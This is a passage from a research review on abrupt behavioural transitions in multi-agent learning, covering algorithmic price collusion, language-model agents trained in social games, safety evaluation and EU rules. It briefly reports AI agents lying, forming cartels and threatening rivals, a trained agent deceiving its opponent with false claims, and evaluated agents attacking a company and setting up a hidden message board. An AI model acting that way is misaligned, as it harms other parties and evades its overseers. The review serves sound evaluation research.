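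3. Train the pairs for ten times as long, 4 million rounds instead of 400,000, and plot their conduct throughout. Compare the cells again after giving the slower learners ten times as many rounds as the faster ones. If the difference disappears, it came from training length.

4. Repeatedly halve the gap between the two learning rates on a logarithmic scale, training 20 pairs at each new value. Five halvings take 100 runs, whereas an even grid with the same final spacing would take 620.

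5. Measure the width of the transition as well as its position. Train pairs at about eight learning rates around the boundary and fit the curve below to the share that cooperates.

share cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp((s − s₀)/w))

Here s is the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate, s₀ is the point where half the pairs cooperate, and w sets the width of the transition. The share of pairs that cooperate falls from 75 to 25 per cent as s rises by 2.2w. If w is 0.05, that drop takes a 29 per cent increase in the learning rate, which is fairly sharp. If w is 0.3, it takes a 4.6-fold increase, which most people would call gradual. The curve assumes that cooperation changes only once, so the researcher should also check that the measured shares do not rise and fall several times.

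If some pairs almost always cooperate and others almost never do in individual runs near s₀, there are probably two attractors, and the curve describes the probability of reaching each one. If most pairs cooperate about half the time, behaviour is changing gradually. Larger training batches reduce noise in the updates, so they should narrow a transition that noise has blurred.

To test for hysteresis, the researcher can raise and then lower the learning rate within a single run, as Barfuss did with γ, and check whether behaviour switches at different values on the way up and on the way down. Slow adaptation can also cause such a gap, so the researcher needs to repeat the test with twice as long at each step. The gap should shrink markedly if slow adaptation caused it, and mostly remain if two attractors did. However, a gap caused by two attractors will also shrink with longer steps if noise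 can push the agents from one attractor to the other.

Finally, the researcher can repeat the search at nearby values of γ and of PPO's entropy bonus, which controls exploration. This shows whether the boundary surrounds a small region or forms the edge of a larger one. Because the search determined which settings were tested, the final estimate of the boundary also needs to be checked with new seeds, for example at learning rates 20 per cent above and below s₀.

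## Pricing algorithms: how collusion depends on learning settings

Studies of pricing algorithms are among the few experiments with nearly enough runs to search for abrupt changes across training settings, because a pair of simulated sellers trains in seconds. Competition authorities follow this work because sellers' software might learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the sellers. In these simulations, average profits change gradually with the learning rate and the discount factor, but they can change abruptly when a constant exploration rate crosses a threshold.

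### The simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a market that several later studies reuse. Two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to make. Both set a price at the same time, and the first seller's sales are

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither seller. Because the products differ, a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers.

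In a single round, sellers who each maximise their own profit charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. A seller who undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn 0.41 for one round, so the market works like a prisoner's dilemma. If sellers respond to any undercutting by charging 1.47 forever (a grim-trigger strategy), monopoly prices can be an equilibrium when the discount factor γ is above about 0.4.

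The collusion index places average profits on a scale between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.28 per seller, for example, gives an index of about 0.5.

The sellers are Q-learners that remember both prices from the previous round. They choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so each seller's table has 3,375 entries (225 possible pairs of previous prices × 15 choices). Each seller explores with probability exp(−βt) in round t, so a lower β means longer exploration. Training ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

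### Gradual averages, scattered runs

Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β, and trained 1,000 pairs of sellers for each combination. Through random exploration alone, sellers tried each table entry about 4 times at the highest β and about 450 times at the lowest. The mean index stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across all combinations. It tended to be highest when sellers learned slowly and explored for a long time, but learning too slowly or exploring for too long lowered it again.

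A tenfold change in the learning rate separated cooperation from defection in Barnett and Burden's neighbouring cells, but here it changes the average by at most 0.2. The map covers learning rates only up to 0.25, so it does not show whether collusion breaks down at higher rates.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for one round. The other seller then cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The sellers had therefore learned to punish price cuts, rather than failing to learn that undercutting was profitable.

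Lowering γ reduced collusion smoothly, from an index above 0.8 to 0.16 at γ = 0.35, but the index rose slightly at still lower values. Calvano and colleagues think the index rose because γ also affects the speed of learning. A new reward makes up roughly α(1 − γ) of an estimate, so at a learning rate α of 0.15, its weight grows from 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 to 0.15 at γ = 0.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, trained 1,800 pairs in almost the same market, with the learning rate at 0.15 and β at 0.000004:

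| Discount factor γ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Mean collusion index | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The mean index rises gradually with γ, but single runs can be far from the mean. The lowest index at γ = 0.95 was 0.13, below the mean at γ = 0.1. An experimenter who trained one pair at each value could therefore conclude that collusion falls as γ rises.

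Unfinished training may explain some of this scatter. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stopped every run after a million rounds, when the sellers were still picking random prices 1.8 per cent of the time. In another experiment at γ = 0.95, with 21 prices and two million rounds, the mean index was 0.86. They attribute the increase to the wider range of prices. Longer training seems a more likely cause, because Calvano and colleagues got 0.85 with 15 prices by training until strategies settled. Even after strategies settled, the index had a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs.

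Eschenbaum and Meylahn also found a sudden collapse of collusion in a variant of Q-learning where sellers keep their strategies fixed for a batch of a million rounds before revising them. The mean index rose to 0.56 at γ = 0.9, but at 0.95 every run ended in competitive pricing. This collapse occurred because a higher γ requires longer batches for the estimates to settle, and the batch length had stayed the same.

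Sellers in the same experiment could choose from only five prices, which created another apparent jump. The mean index rose from −0.03 at γ = 0.1 to 0.32 at γ = 0.3, then barely changed up to γ = 0.5. When both sellers charge the same price, the two prices nearest the competitive level give indices of −0.16 and 0.32, so most of the jump comes from sellers moving from one available price to the next.

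### A threshold in the exploration rate

In Calvano and colleagues' market, β controls how long sellers explore, but exploration always fades eventually. When sellers instead explore at a constant rate ε, that rate can determine whether they cooperate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed this for two Q-learners that have no memory and so cannot punish each other.

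Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has 2 dollars and may put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player ends up with 3.6 dollars if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player ends up with 1.8 and the other with 3.8.

Banchio and Mantegazza analysed the learners with a fluid approximation. They imagined updates that become ever more frequent and proportionally smaller, until the randomness averages out. Each estimate then follows a smooth path:

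rate of change of Q(a) = α × (probability of taking a) × (expected reward + γ max Q − Q(a))

Unlike the smooth Q-learning equation, this one takes into account that learners correct their estimates for rare actions less often. If ε is 0.1 and random choices include both actions, the learner corrects the estimate for its preferred action 19 times as often as the estimate for the other action.

This imbalance lets cooperation recover after it breaks down. Suppose both players prefer to cooperate. Their occasional random defections earn slightly more, so the estimate for defecting slowly overtakes the one for cooperating. One player starts to defect, and the other soon follows. They now earn only 2 each, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly because they update it in almost every round. They rarely try cooperating, so its estimate stays close to what they earned when both cooperated.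 Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both players return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It fails if the players explore a lot, because they then try cooperating often enough during mutual defection to learn that it pays badly. For players that start with the same estimates, the cooperative outcome exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit is 0.18 at g = 1.2, 0.42 at g = 1.5 and 0.67 at g = 1.8. It does not depend on the learning rate or on γ. Their formulas also give the share of time for which the players prefer cooperation in that outcome. For g = 1.8 it works out as follows:

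| Exploration rate ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time preferring cooperation | 99% | 97% | 90% | 79% | 66% | 60% | 0% |

The share falls ever more steeply to one half and then drops to zero, so the transition is discontinuous. Mutual defection is stable on both sides of the limit, so in the approximation, a pair that high exploration has pushed into defection stays there when exploration falls again.

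The proof covers only players with identical starting estimates. The equations can be chaotic from other starting points, although the formula for the share of time still fitted Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations fairly well. The approximation also holds only over a fixed period, so it is consistent with the eventual collapse that Xu and Zhao proved for learners that explore very rarely.

Exploration stops mattering if sellers can work out what their other prices would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners who update all their estimates at the same speed learn the dominant action, if there is one. Suppose two sellers can each charge 0.5 or 2. They earn 1 each if both charge the high price and 0.625 each if both charge the low one, while a seller who undercuts the other earns 1.25. Sellers who update only their estimate for the price they charged can get stuck at the high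 price, while sellers who update their estimates for both prices always end up at the low one.

### When sellers use different settings

So far both sellers have had identical settings, but real competitors choose their own. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, fixed β for one seller in Calvano and colleagues' market and varied it for the other. After training, the seller that had explored for longer earned more. They attribute this to the seller still learning after its rival had settled into a fixed strategy, which it could then learn to exploit.

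*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) proves that if only one of two sellers without memory explores, and does so at a constant rate, both end up preferring the competitive action. The explorer still cooperates by accident when it explores. In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8, if one player explores at a rate of 0.2 and the other never does, the explorer earns 1.98 per round and the other earns 2.18.

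The player who never explores therefore earns more than the 2 that mutual defection pays, but less than under spontaneous coupling. By Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas, two players who both explore at a rate of 0.2 can earn about 3.4 each.

In Conjeaud's simulations, a player who explores somewhat more than the other can benefit, because it learns sooner that defecting is profitable and defects while the other is still cooperating. As the gap in exploration grows, these one-sided phases become longer and more frequent, while phases of mutual cooperation become shorter. If either player explores too much, cooperation disappears and both players are worse off.

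Carissimo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They gave each seller ten possible values each for the learning rate, exploration rate and γ, and simulated all one million pairs of settings 40 times each. In the pairs where neither seller could earn more without the other earning less, one seller learned fast, explored often and had a high γ. The other learned slowly, explored little, had a low γ and earned more.

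The studies probably disagree in large part because they measure profits differently. Carissimo and colleagues averaged profits over all 40,000 rounds of learning, so every random price lowered the measured profit, whereas Grondin and colleagues measured profits after training. Conjeaud's sellers also lose profit by exploring, but they earn extra when they randomly defect against a cooperating partner.

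### Whether collusion needs coordinated settings

Grondin and colleagues conclude that collusion between simple learners depends heavily on matched settings, which competitors have no particular reason to choose. Competitors could agree on their settings or get the same trained algorithm from a third party. But Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission says existing rules already cover both practices.

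Carissimo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating the choice of settings as a game between the sellers' designers. The game has one equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a γ of 0.22. These settings produce noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate, which the paper calls algorithm orchestration.

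Conjeaud also treats the choice of settings as a game, but proves that every equilibrium is collusive. A seller can guarantee itself more than the competitive profit, on average, by never exploring. If the rival explores, the seller profits from the rival's accidental cooperation. If the rival does not explore either, both earn at least the competitive profit from every starting point, and settle into lasting cooperation from some of them. Every seller must therefore earn more than the competitive profit, on average, in any equilibrium.

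These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Conjeaud counts any profit above the competitive level as collusive, and the equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues found meets that definition. The two papers differ on how much collusion remains when sellers choose their settings independently.

Conjeaud simulated a version of Calvano and colleagues' market in which each seller could choose from 40 exploration rates, and found two equilibria. Neither seller explores in the first, while in the second both explore at the same rate, above the one that would maximise their joint profit. If sellers keep adjusting their rates in response to each other, they mostly move towards the second equilibrium. Competition over exploration rates therefore weakened collusion in these simulations but did not end it.

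Both models leave out choices that could change the result. In Carissimo and colleagues' model, designers could choose only constant exploration rates and ten values of γ, none between 0.89 and 1. These limits exclude the fading exploration and the γ of 0.95 that produced high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. Carissimo and colleagues call fading exploration a poor choice for a designer, but they cannot test that by searching only constant rates. Conjeaud's sellers have no memory and choose only their exploration rate. They also care only about long-run profits, so a long and costly learning period does not deter them.

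Sellers could avoid that cost by training in a simulation first, but what they learn is specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners and switched off exploration, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. But the sellers kept learning, and most of the collusion returned in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Grondin and colleagues argue that more capable algorithms could make collusion robust. They trained a deep Q-network that learns from both stored and new observations, and it quickly reached collusive prices with a seller that followed a fixed strategy. But they rewarded the network for its rival's profit as well as its own, so this result does not show that an algorithm rewarded only for its own profit would collude.

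### What an auditor could infer from one pair of sellers

Carissimo and colleagues propose a test that uses only two sellers' prices to check whether the designers of their pricing algorithms chose their settings independently. Prices that are noisy, similar for both sellers and close to the competitive level are consistent with independent choices. The test rejects independence if the prices are steady, differ between the sellers or are well above the competitive level.

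In Conjeaud's model, an auditor using this test could accuse sellers who chose independently. If two sellers never explore, their prices have no random noise, and in the equilibrium with too much exploration, prices are noisy and above the competitive level. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well the auditor knows the market and the settings that were available to the designers.

An auditor who can query the trained strategies learns more. Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest recording, for every pair of prices, which pair the sellers would charge next, and drawing the results as a graph whose arrows show how the sellers return to their usual prices after a disturbance. If the sellers punish price cuts, many of the return paths should pass through the same pair of low prices. In the median run among those with γ = 0.95 and an index above 0.8, 223 of 224 return paths passed through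 a single pair.

Across all 1,800 runs, the number of return paths through the busiest pair correlated at 0.67 with the collusion index. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present this count as a way to decide which sellers to investigate, since it has no fixed cut-off and cannot reveal an agreement. The count can also be high when there is little collusion. When they combined sellers that had trained with different partners, an average of 89 return paths still passed through one pair, although the mean index was only 0.14.

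Neither method shows how much the outcome depended on chance. To measure that, the auditor would have to retrain the algorithms many times with the same settings. One competitive result would not rule out collusion, because runs at γ = 0.95 varied widely.

Identical settings also do not prove that sellers coordinated. In the equilibria that Carissimo et al. and Conjeaud found, sellers who choose independently end up with the same settings. An auditor would learn more by retraining the pair of algorithms with one seller's settings changed and the other's held fixed. If a seller could have earned much more by changing its own settings, the auditor has grounds to ask why it did not, although the seller may never have tried other settings.

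## What sharp transitions mean for safety evaluation

Like auditors of pricing algorithms, safety evaluators have reason to care about training settings, because the system they test may come from a different training run than the system people later use. The worry rests on three premises:

1. An evaluation examines agents from one training configuration, or a few.
2. The systems later in use come from somewhat different configurations.
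3. Behaviour can change abruptly between one configuration and another close to it.

If all three are true, a good result may not carry over to the systems in use.

### How well the premises hold

Evaluators seldom see many configurations of a large model, because each training run is expensive. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play games with each other. One training run on their most complex game took about 48 hours on an H100 AI processor. They tried a handful of settings, then did eight training runs with different random seeds using the settings they chose. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, could train 10 million pairs of simulated sellers.

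Later systems often differ so much from the ones evaluators tested that the results may not apply to them, even without sharp transitions. Anderson (2026) gives an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses, Anthropic's Claude models often lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. An evaluator would expect a change like that to matter, but if transitions are sharp, a change that seems too small to justify a new evaluation could also have a large effect.

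Whether behaviour changes abruptly depends on the game and the learners. A slight rise in temperature can stop agents from hunting stag, but *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports only a steady decline in cooperation, even though the optimiser and loss function affected how much the agents cooperated.

Even where a sharp boundary exists, a small change in a training setting will usually not cross it. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale of learning rates spanning three powers of ten. A 10 per cent change in the learning rate then has about a 1 per cent chance of crossing it, and a tenfold change has about a one in three chance. This estimate assumes that developers choose settings without regard to the boundary, but tuning can bring the settings close to it, as happened in Piche and colleagues'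 experiments.

### Language models trained together

Piche and colleagues used three games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They renamed the actions A and B so that the models would not simply reproduce material about the game from their training data. In another game, two agents divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Agents average 50 each per round if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if they always claim all ten coins.

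Piche and colleagues first used GRPO, a standard training method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. This result did not depend on finely tuned settings, and it matches what small neural networks usually do in the prisoner's dilemma.

To get cooperation, they used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than average. GRPO reinforces an agent's action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

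A₁ + βγA₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage in the same round. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The number β sets the strength of this reciprocity.

Every seed became greedy with β at zero. If β is too large, the extra term can dominate training and favour actions that are bad for the agent. Piche and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96, and chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed. This was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the game with hats, books and balls, and 2 in Trust-and-Split. This implies that half the chosen value was not reliable enough in the last two games. Three values are too few to show whether the change between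 them is abrupt.

Even at the chosen settings, about two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, agents playing against themselves averaged 41.6 per round. If the agents from the two greedy seeds earned 27.5, those from the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average is not typical of either group.

A split like this could mean there are two basins of attraction, but it may have a more mundane cause. In the failing runs, the models' word probabilities during play stopped matching those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the agents often failed to follow the required format.

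Evidence from small games extends only partly to language models. Standard training leads to defection both in the simple learners used in these games and in language models, and the feedback between learners that causes many sharp transitions could arise in any kind of learner. But the thresholds from small games do not apply to language models. The critical temperature of 0.363 in the stag hunt follows from that game's payoffs and from agents that keep one number per action. Language models start with behavior learned from human text, and training adjusts millions of weights. Piche and colleagues' sweep shows that the outcome can depend on β and the seed, but finding a bifurcation would take many more values of β and many more runs.

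### Models with fixed weights

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights. If people use it exactly as tested, among the same kinds of partners, its evaluation does not depend on how nearby training settings would have turned out. For example, if the model cooperates in tests, it does not matter that doubling the learning rate would have produced a defector, because nobody is using that version. Nearby settings can matter when the model is retrained or keeps learning, when the tests use small stand-ins, or when it interacts with agents that other people train.

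Suppose a developer evaluates one of Piche and colleagues' cooperative agents, then trains a replacement with the same settings and a new seed. If two in eight runs produce greedy agents, the estimated chance that the replacement is greedy is 25 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. The evaluation remains accurate for the first agent, but it is weak evidence about the replacement.

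Some agents keep learning while in use, so an early test can miss later changes, such as the breakdown of cooperation among Goll and colleagues' Q-learners. A model with fixed weights can also change its behaviour in response to what other agents write. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and set up a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it illustrates how behaviour can spread through shared text without any change in weights.

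Evaluators may test a smaller model or a smaller group of agents because the real one is too expensive. Training settings that work in one setup do not always work in another, even when the models are the same size. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct with settings that had worked for a Qwen model, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and produced malformed text. That failure was easy to see, but a switch from cooperation to exploitation might not be.

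Group size can matter as much. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a population with varied learning rates learned to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The transition between defection and cooperation also became sharper as the population grew. A test with two agents would have wrongly suggested that the population would defect, and a test with a moderate number would have made the transition look more gradual than it is in a large population.

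Other people's agents are the hardest case for the objection, because they can change a model's results while its weights stay the same. Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and did little reasoning before answering. The Qwen agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. A new agent trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

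Evaluators can learn something about a fixed model by training opponents to exploit it, but they cannot reproduce every setting that other developers might choose. The population with varied learning rates had the same average rate as the population that learned to defect, so a developer who knew only its own agent's rate could not have predicted the outcome.

### What developers test and what researchers recommend

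Few published evaluations cover such cases. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards (the reports that accompany new models) were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5's multi-agent capabilities. He argues that tests of single agents cannot show how a group will develop or what it will be able to do, because a group may lack safety properties that each member has.

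The incidents in his review are a stronger reason for multi-agent testing than for worry about hyperparameters. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under another agent's direction. Because this cause lies in what the agents practised, it would call for an evaluation even if behaviour never changed abruptly with the learning rate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report for the same foundation, warns that a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly change how a whole system behaves. Its example of a hyperparameter with this effect is the exploration rate in Leonardos and Piliouras's work. Piliouras also co-wrote the report, so the warning adds little independent evidence. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied such dynamics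 in small, abstract games with simple learners.

For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require monitoring, with a pause or a return to earlier strategies if behaviour crosses set thresholds. Financial markets already use such pauses. Trading stopped temporarily during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators could also limit the size and frequency of learning updates, limit the number of agents that interact, or restrict simultaneous updates.

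Each of these measures works better for some kinds of jump than for others. Smaller updates would prevent the overshooting in the two-road game, but stag hunting collapses at a high temperature however small the updates are. Because of hysteresis, restoring the old settings may not restore the old behaviour. Recovering it might require all the agents to return to their earlier strategies together.

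Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with varied partners, since many proofs that learning converges assume that every agent learns in a similar way. Developers whose agents will interact once deployed may need to test them together, but commercial secrecy could prevent this unless governments help arrange it. For systems that keep learning, Hammond and colleagues point to "reward reports", which document how a system adapts after deployment. The usual "model card" describes a system whose training has ended.

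### When European developers must evaluate again

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts prepared. The code's rules on evaluation are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has published online.

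These rules let a developer rely on an earlier model to a limited extent. Before release, the developer must normally test a model itself and also have independent outside evaluators test it. It can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

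- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

These conditions compare the finished models and do not mention training settings. That is reasonable if the developer examines the right behaviour. But the benchmarks measure capabilities, and cooperation also depends on how an agent tends to use them. Suppose a new seed turns a cooperative agent into one that exploits its partners, without changing its benchmark scores. The third condition covers only known differences, so it would not apply unless the developer had tested how the new model treats other agents.

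A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a developer that trains three sizes of a model at once, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The smaller model will probably be less capable, but not necessarily more cooperative. In the sweep by Leibo and colleagues, larger networks were more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another.

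The code also requires a new assessment if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include further training that materially changes the model's propensities and new ways of integrating the model into other systems. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. A sharp transition could defeat this rule, because a developer who made only a small change to training might see no reason to reassess the model.

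Under the chapter, developers must consider collusion, conflict and failed coordination with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a failure to cooperate matters mainly if it could contribute to one of these or to another risk of similar scale. The code does not cover simple pricing algorithms.

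### Testing nearby settings

To check whether a good result survives small changes to training, a developer can locate any boundary near the chosen settings and repeat the evaluation on both sides. The main obstacle is computing time. Suppose the developer varies five settings, one at a time, by one step up and one step down. With the original settings, that makes 11 combinations. With 20 seeds per combination and 48 hours per run, as in Trust-and-Split, the test takes about 10,600 processor-hours. Trying every combination of three values for all five settings would take about 233,000 processor-hours, or 27 years on one processor.

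The test that needs less compute can miss interactions between settings, and even 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 14 per cent. Nobody could repeat the full training of a leading language model this many times, but a developer might be able to vary the last stage.

Safety test results would be more useful if developers also reported how far the training settings were from the nearest change in behaviour. For example, two pairs of agents playing the stag hunt, one trained at a temperature of 0.1 and the other at 0.35, might both pass a test for hunting stag at least 80 per cent of the time. The test would not distinguish them, even though the first pair could withstand a 3.6-fold increase in temperature before its equilibrium vanished and the second only a 4 per cent increase.

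The distance also depends on whose settings change. If one hunter stays at 0.1 and only the other explores more, stag hunting persists through an almost tenfold increase, compared with a 3.6-fold increase when both explore more. An evaluator who controls only one agent could therefore report too large a margin.

A search can also only put an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary. If it finds one at twice the learning rate, another could still be closer, either between two tested values or along a setting that nobody varied. Still, a rough estimate would help developers choose settings. Piche and colleagues' smallest reliable β leaves little margin on one side, so a value near the middle of the reliable range would probably be safer.

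### Regions that learning cannot leave

A proof can sometimes rule out a change in behaviour without a search for boundaries. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) look for trapping regions, which are sets of joint policies that learning can never leave once inside. Let x be all the agents' parameters, F(x) the direction in which they update, and η the learning rate. A region is trapping if x + ηF(x) lies strictly inside it for every x in the region.

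Checking every point would be impractical. For a box-shaped region and a small enough learning rate, it is sufficient to check that the updates on every face of the box point inwards. Czechowski and Oliehoek also give a safe limit on the learning rate:

η < (smallest inward push on any face) / (L × largest push anywhere in the box)

where L is an upper bound on how quickly the push changes from one point to another.

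The stag hunt shows why this could help with nearby settings. If both hunters start out hunting stag between 80 and 99 per cent of the time, a single calculation shows that, with small steps and no noise, they stay in that range at any temperature T between 0.22 and 0.36, even if their temperatures differ or change during training. By the smooth Q-learning equation, a hunter's log-odds of hunting stag change at the rate 2.5x − 1.5 − T ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is that hunter's own probability and x is the partner's. For any partner in the range, this rate is positive at y = 0.8 if T is below 0.36, which keeps y from falling below the range, and negative at y = 0.99 if T is above 0.22, which keeps y from rising above it.

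The agents do not have to converge for this to work. In one of Czechowski and Oliehoek's examples, two learners with one parameter each minimise x⁴ + εxy and y⁴ − εxy. The equilibrium at zero repels them, so they end up in a cycle. For a box extending 0.1 either side of zero, the updates on the edges point inwards if ε is below 0.04. Czechowski and Oliehoek also count ε = 0.04 as a success, with a learning-rate limit of 10⁻¹⁷, but the inward push at some corners is then exactly zero, so that limit is probably a rounding error.

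Their more practical example has four simulated road junctions. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic and learns to reduce waiting times. In the candidate region, each direction gets at least 20 seconds of green light. Czechowski and Oliehoek had no formula for the updates, so they sampled 125 points on each of the region's eight faces and found that the updates pointed inwards at all of them. This took about half an hour on 32 processors.

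The sampled timings are 5 seconds apart in each direction, so the updates could point outwards somewhere between them. Proving that they point inwards everywhere would require a bound on how quickly the updates change. The theorem also assumes that the same parameters always produce the same update, but noisy rewards could push real learners out of a region where the average update would keep them.

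The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At five points per direction, the junctions needed 1,000 samples, but two Q-learners with eight entries each, or 16 parameters in total, would need about a trillion. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that the method could apply to large networks if only the last layer keeps learning, but that layer alone can have far more than 16 parameters.

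A trapping region also depends on the learning rules of every agent. Czechowski and Oliehoek imagine a road authority that approves the algorithms of automated road users before they go into service. Such approval might work on public roads, where an authority can keep unapproved vehicles out, but would be harder in an open market where anyone can introduce a new agent.

### Training for stability

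Developers can also try to make training itself less prone to sudden changes. Rudd-Jones and colleagues want to use measurements of stability and sensitivity to control how agents learn, possibly by adding a penalty for unstable learning to the training objective. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a modified version of GRPO for language models, addresses a more basic kind of instability. When three agents were trained together on a search task with ordinary GRPO, the updates to one of them suddenly became very large, and training failed with a numerical error. Dr. MAS kept every agent's updates small, and training converged.

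Steady updates do not guarantee good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues' models drifted towards defection under standard training, and smoother training could have led to the same result. A penalty for moving away from the original, more cooperative model would address the drift more directly, but it has to be strong enough. Training in the two games about dividing items included a small penalty of this kind, yet with β at zero the models still became greedy with every random seed.
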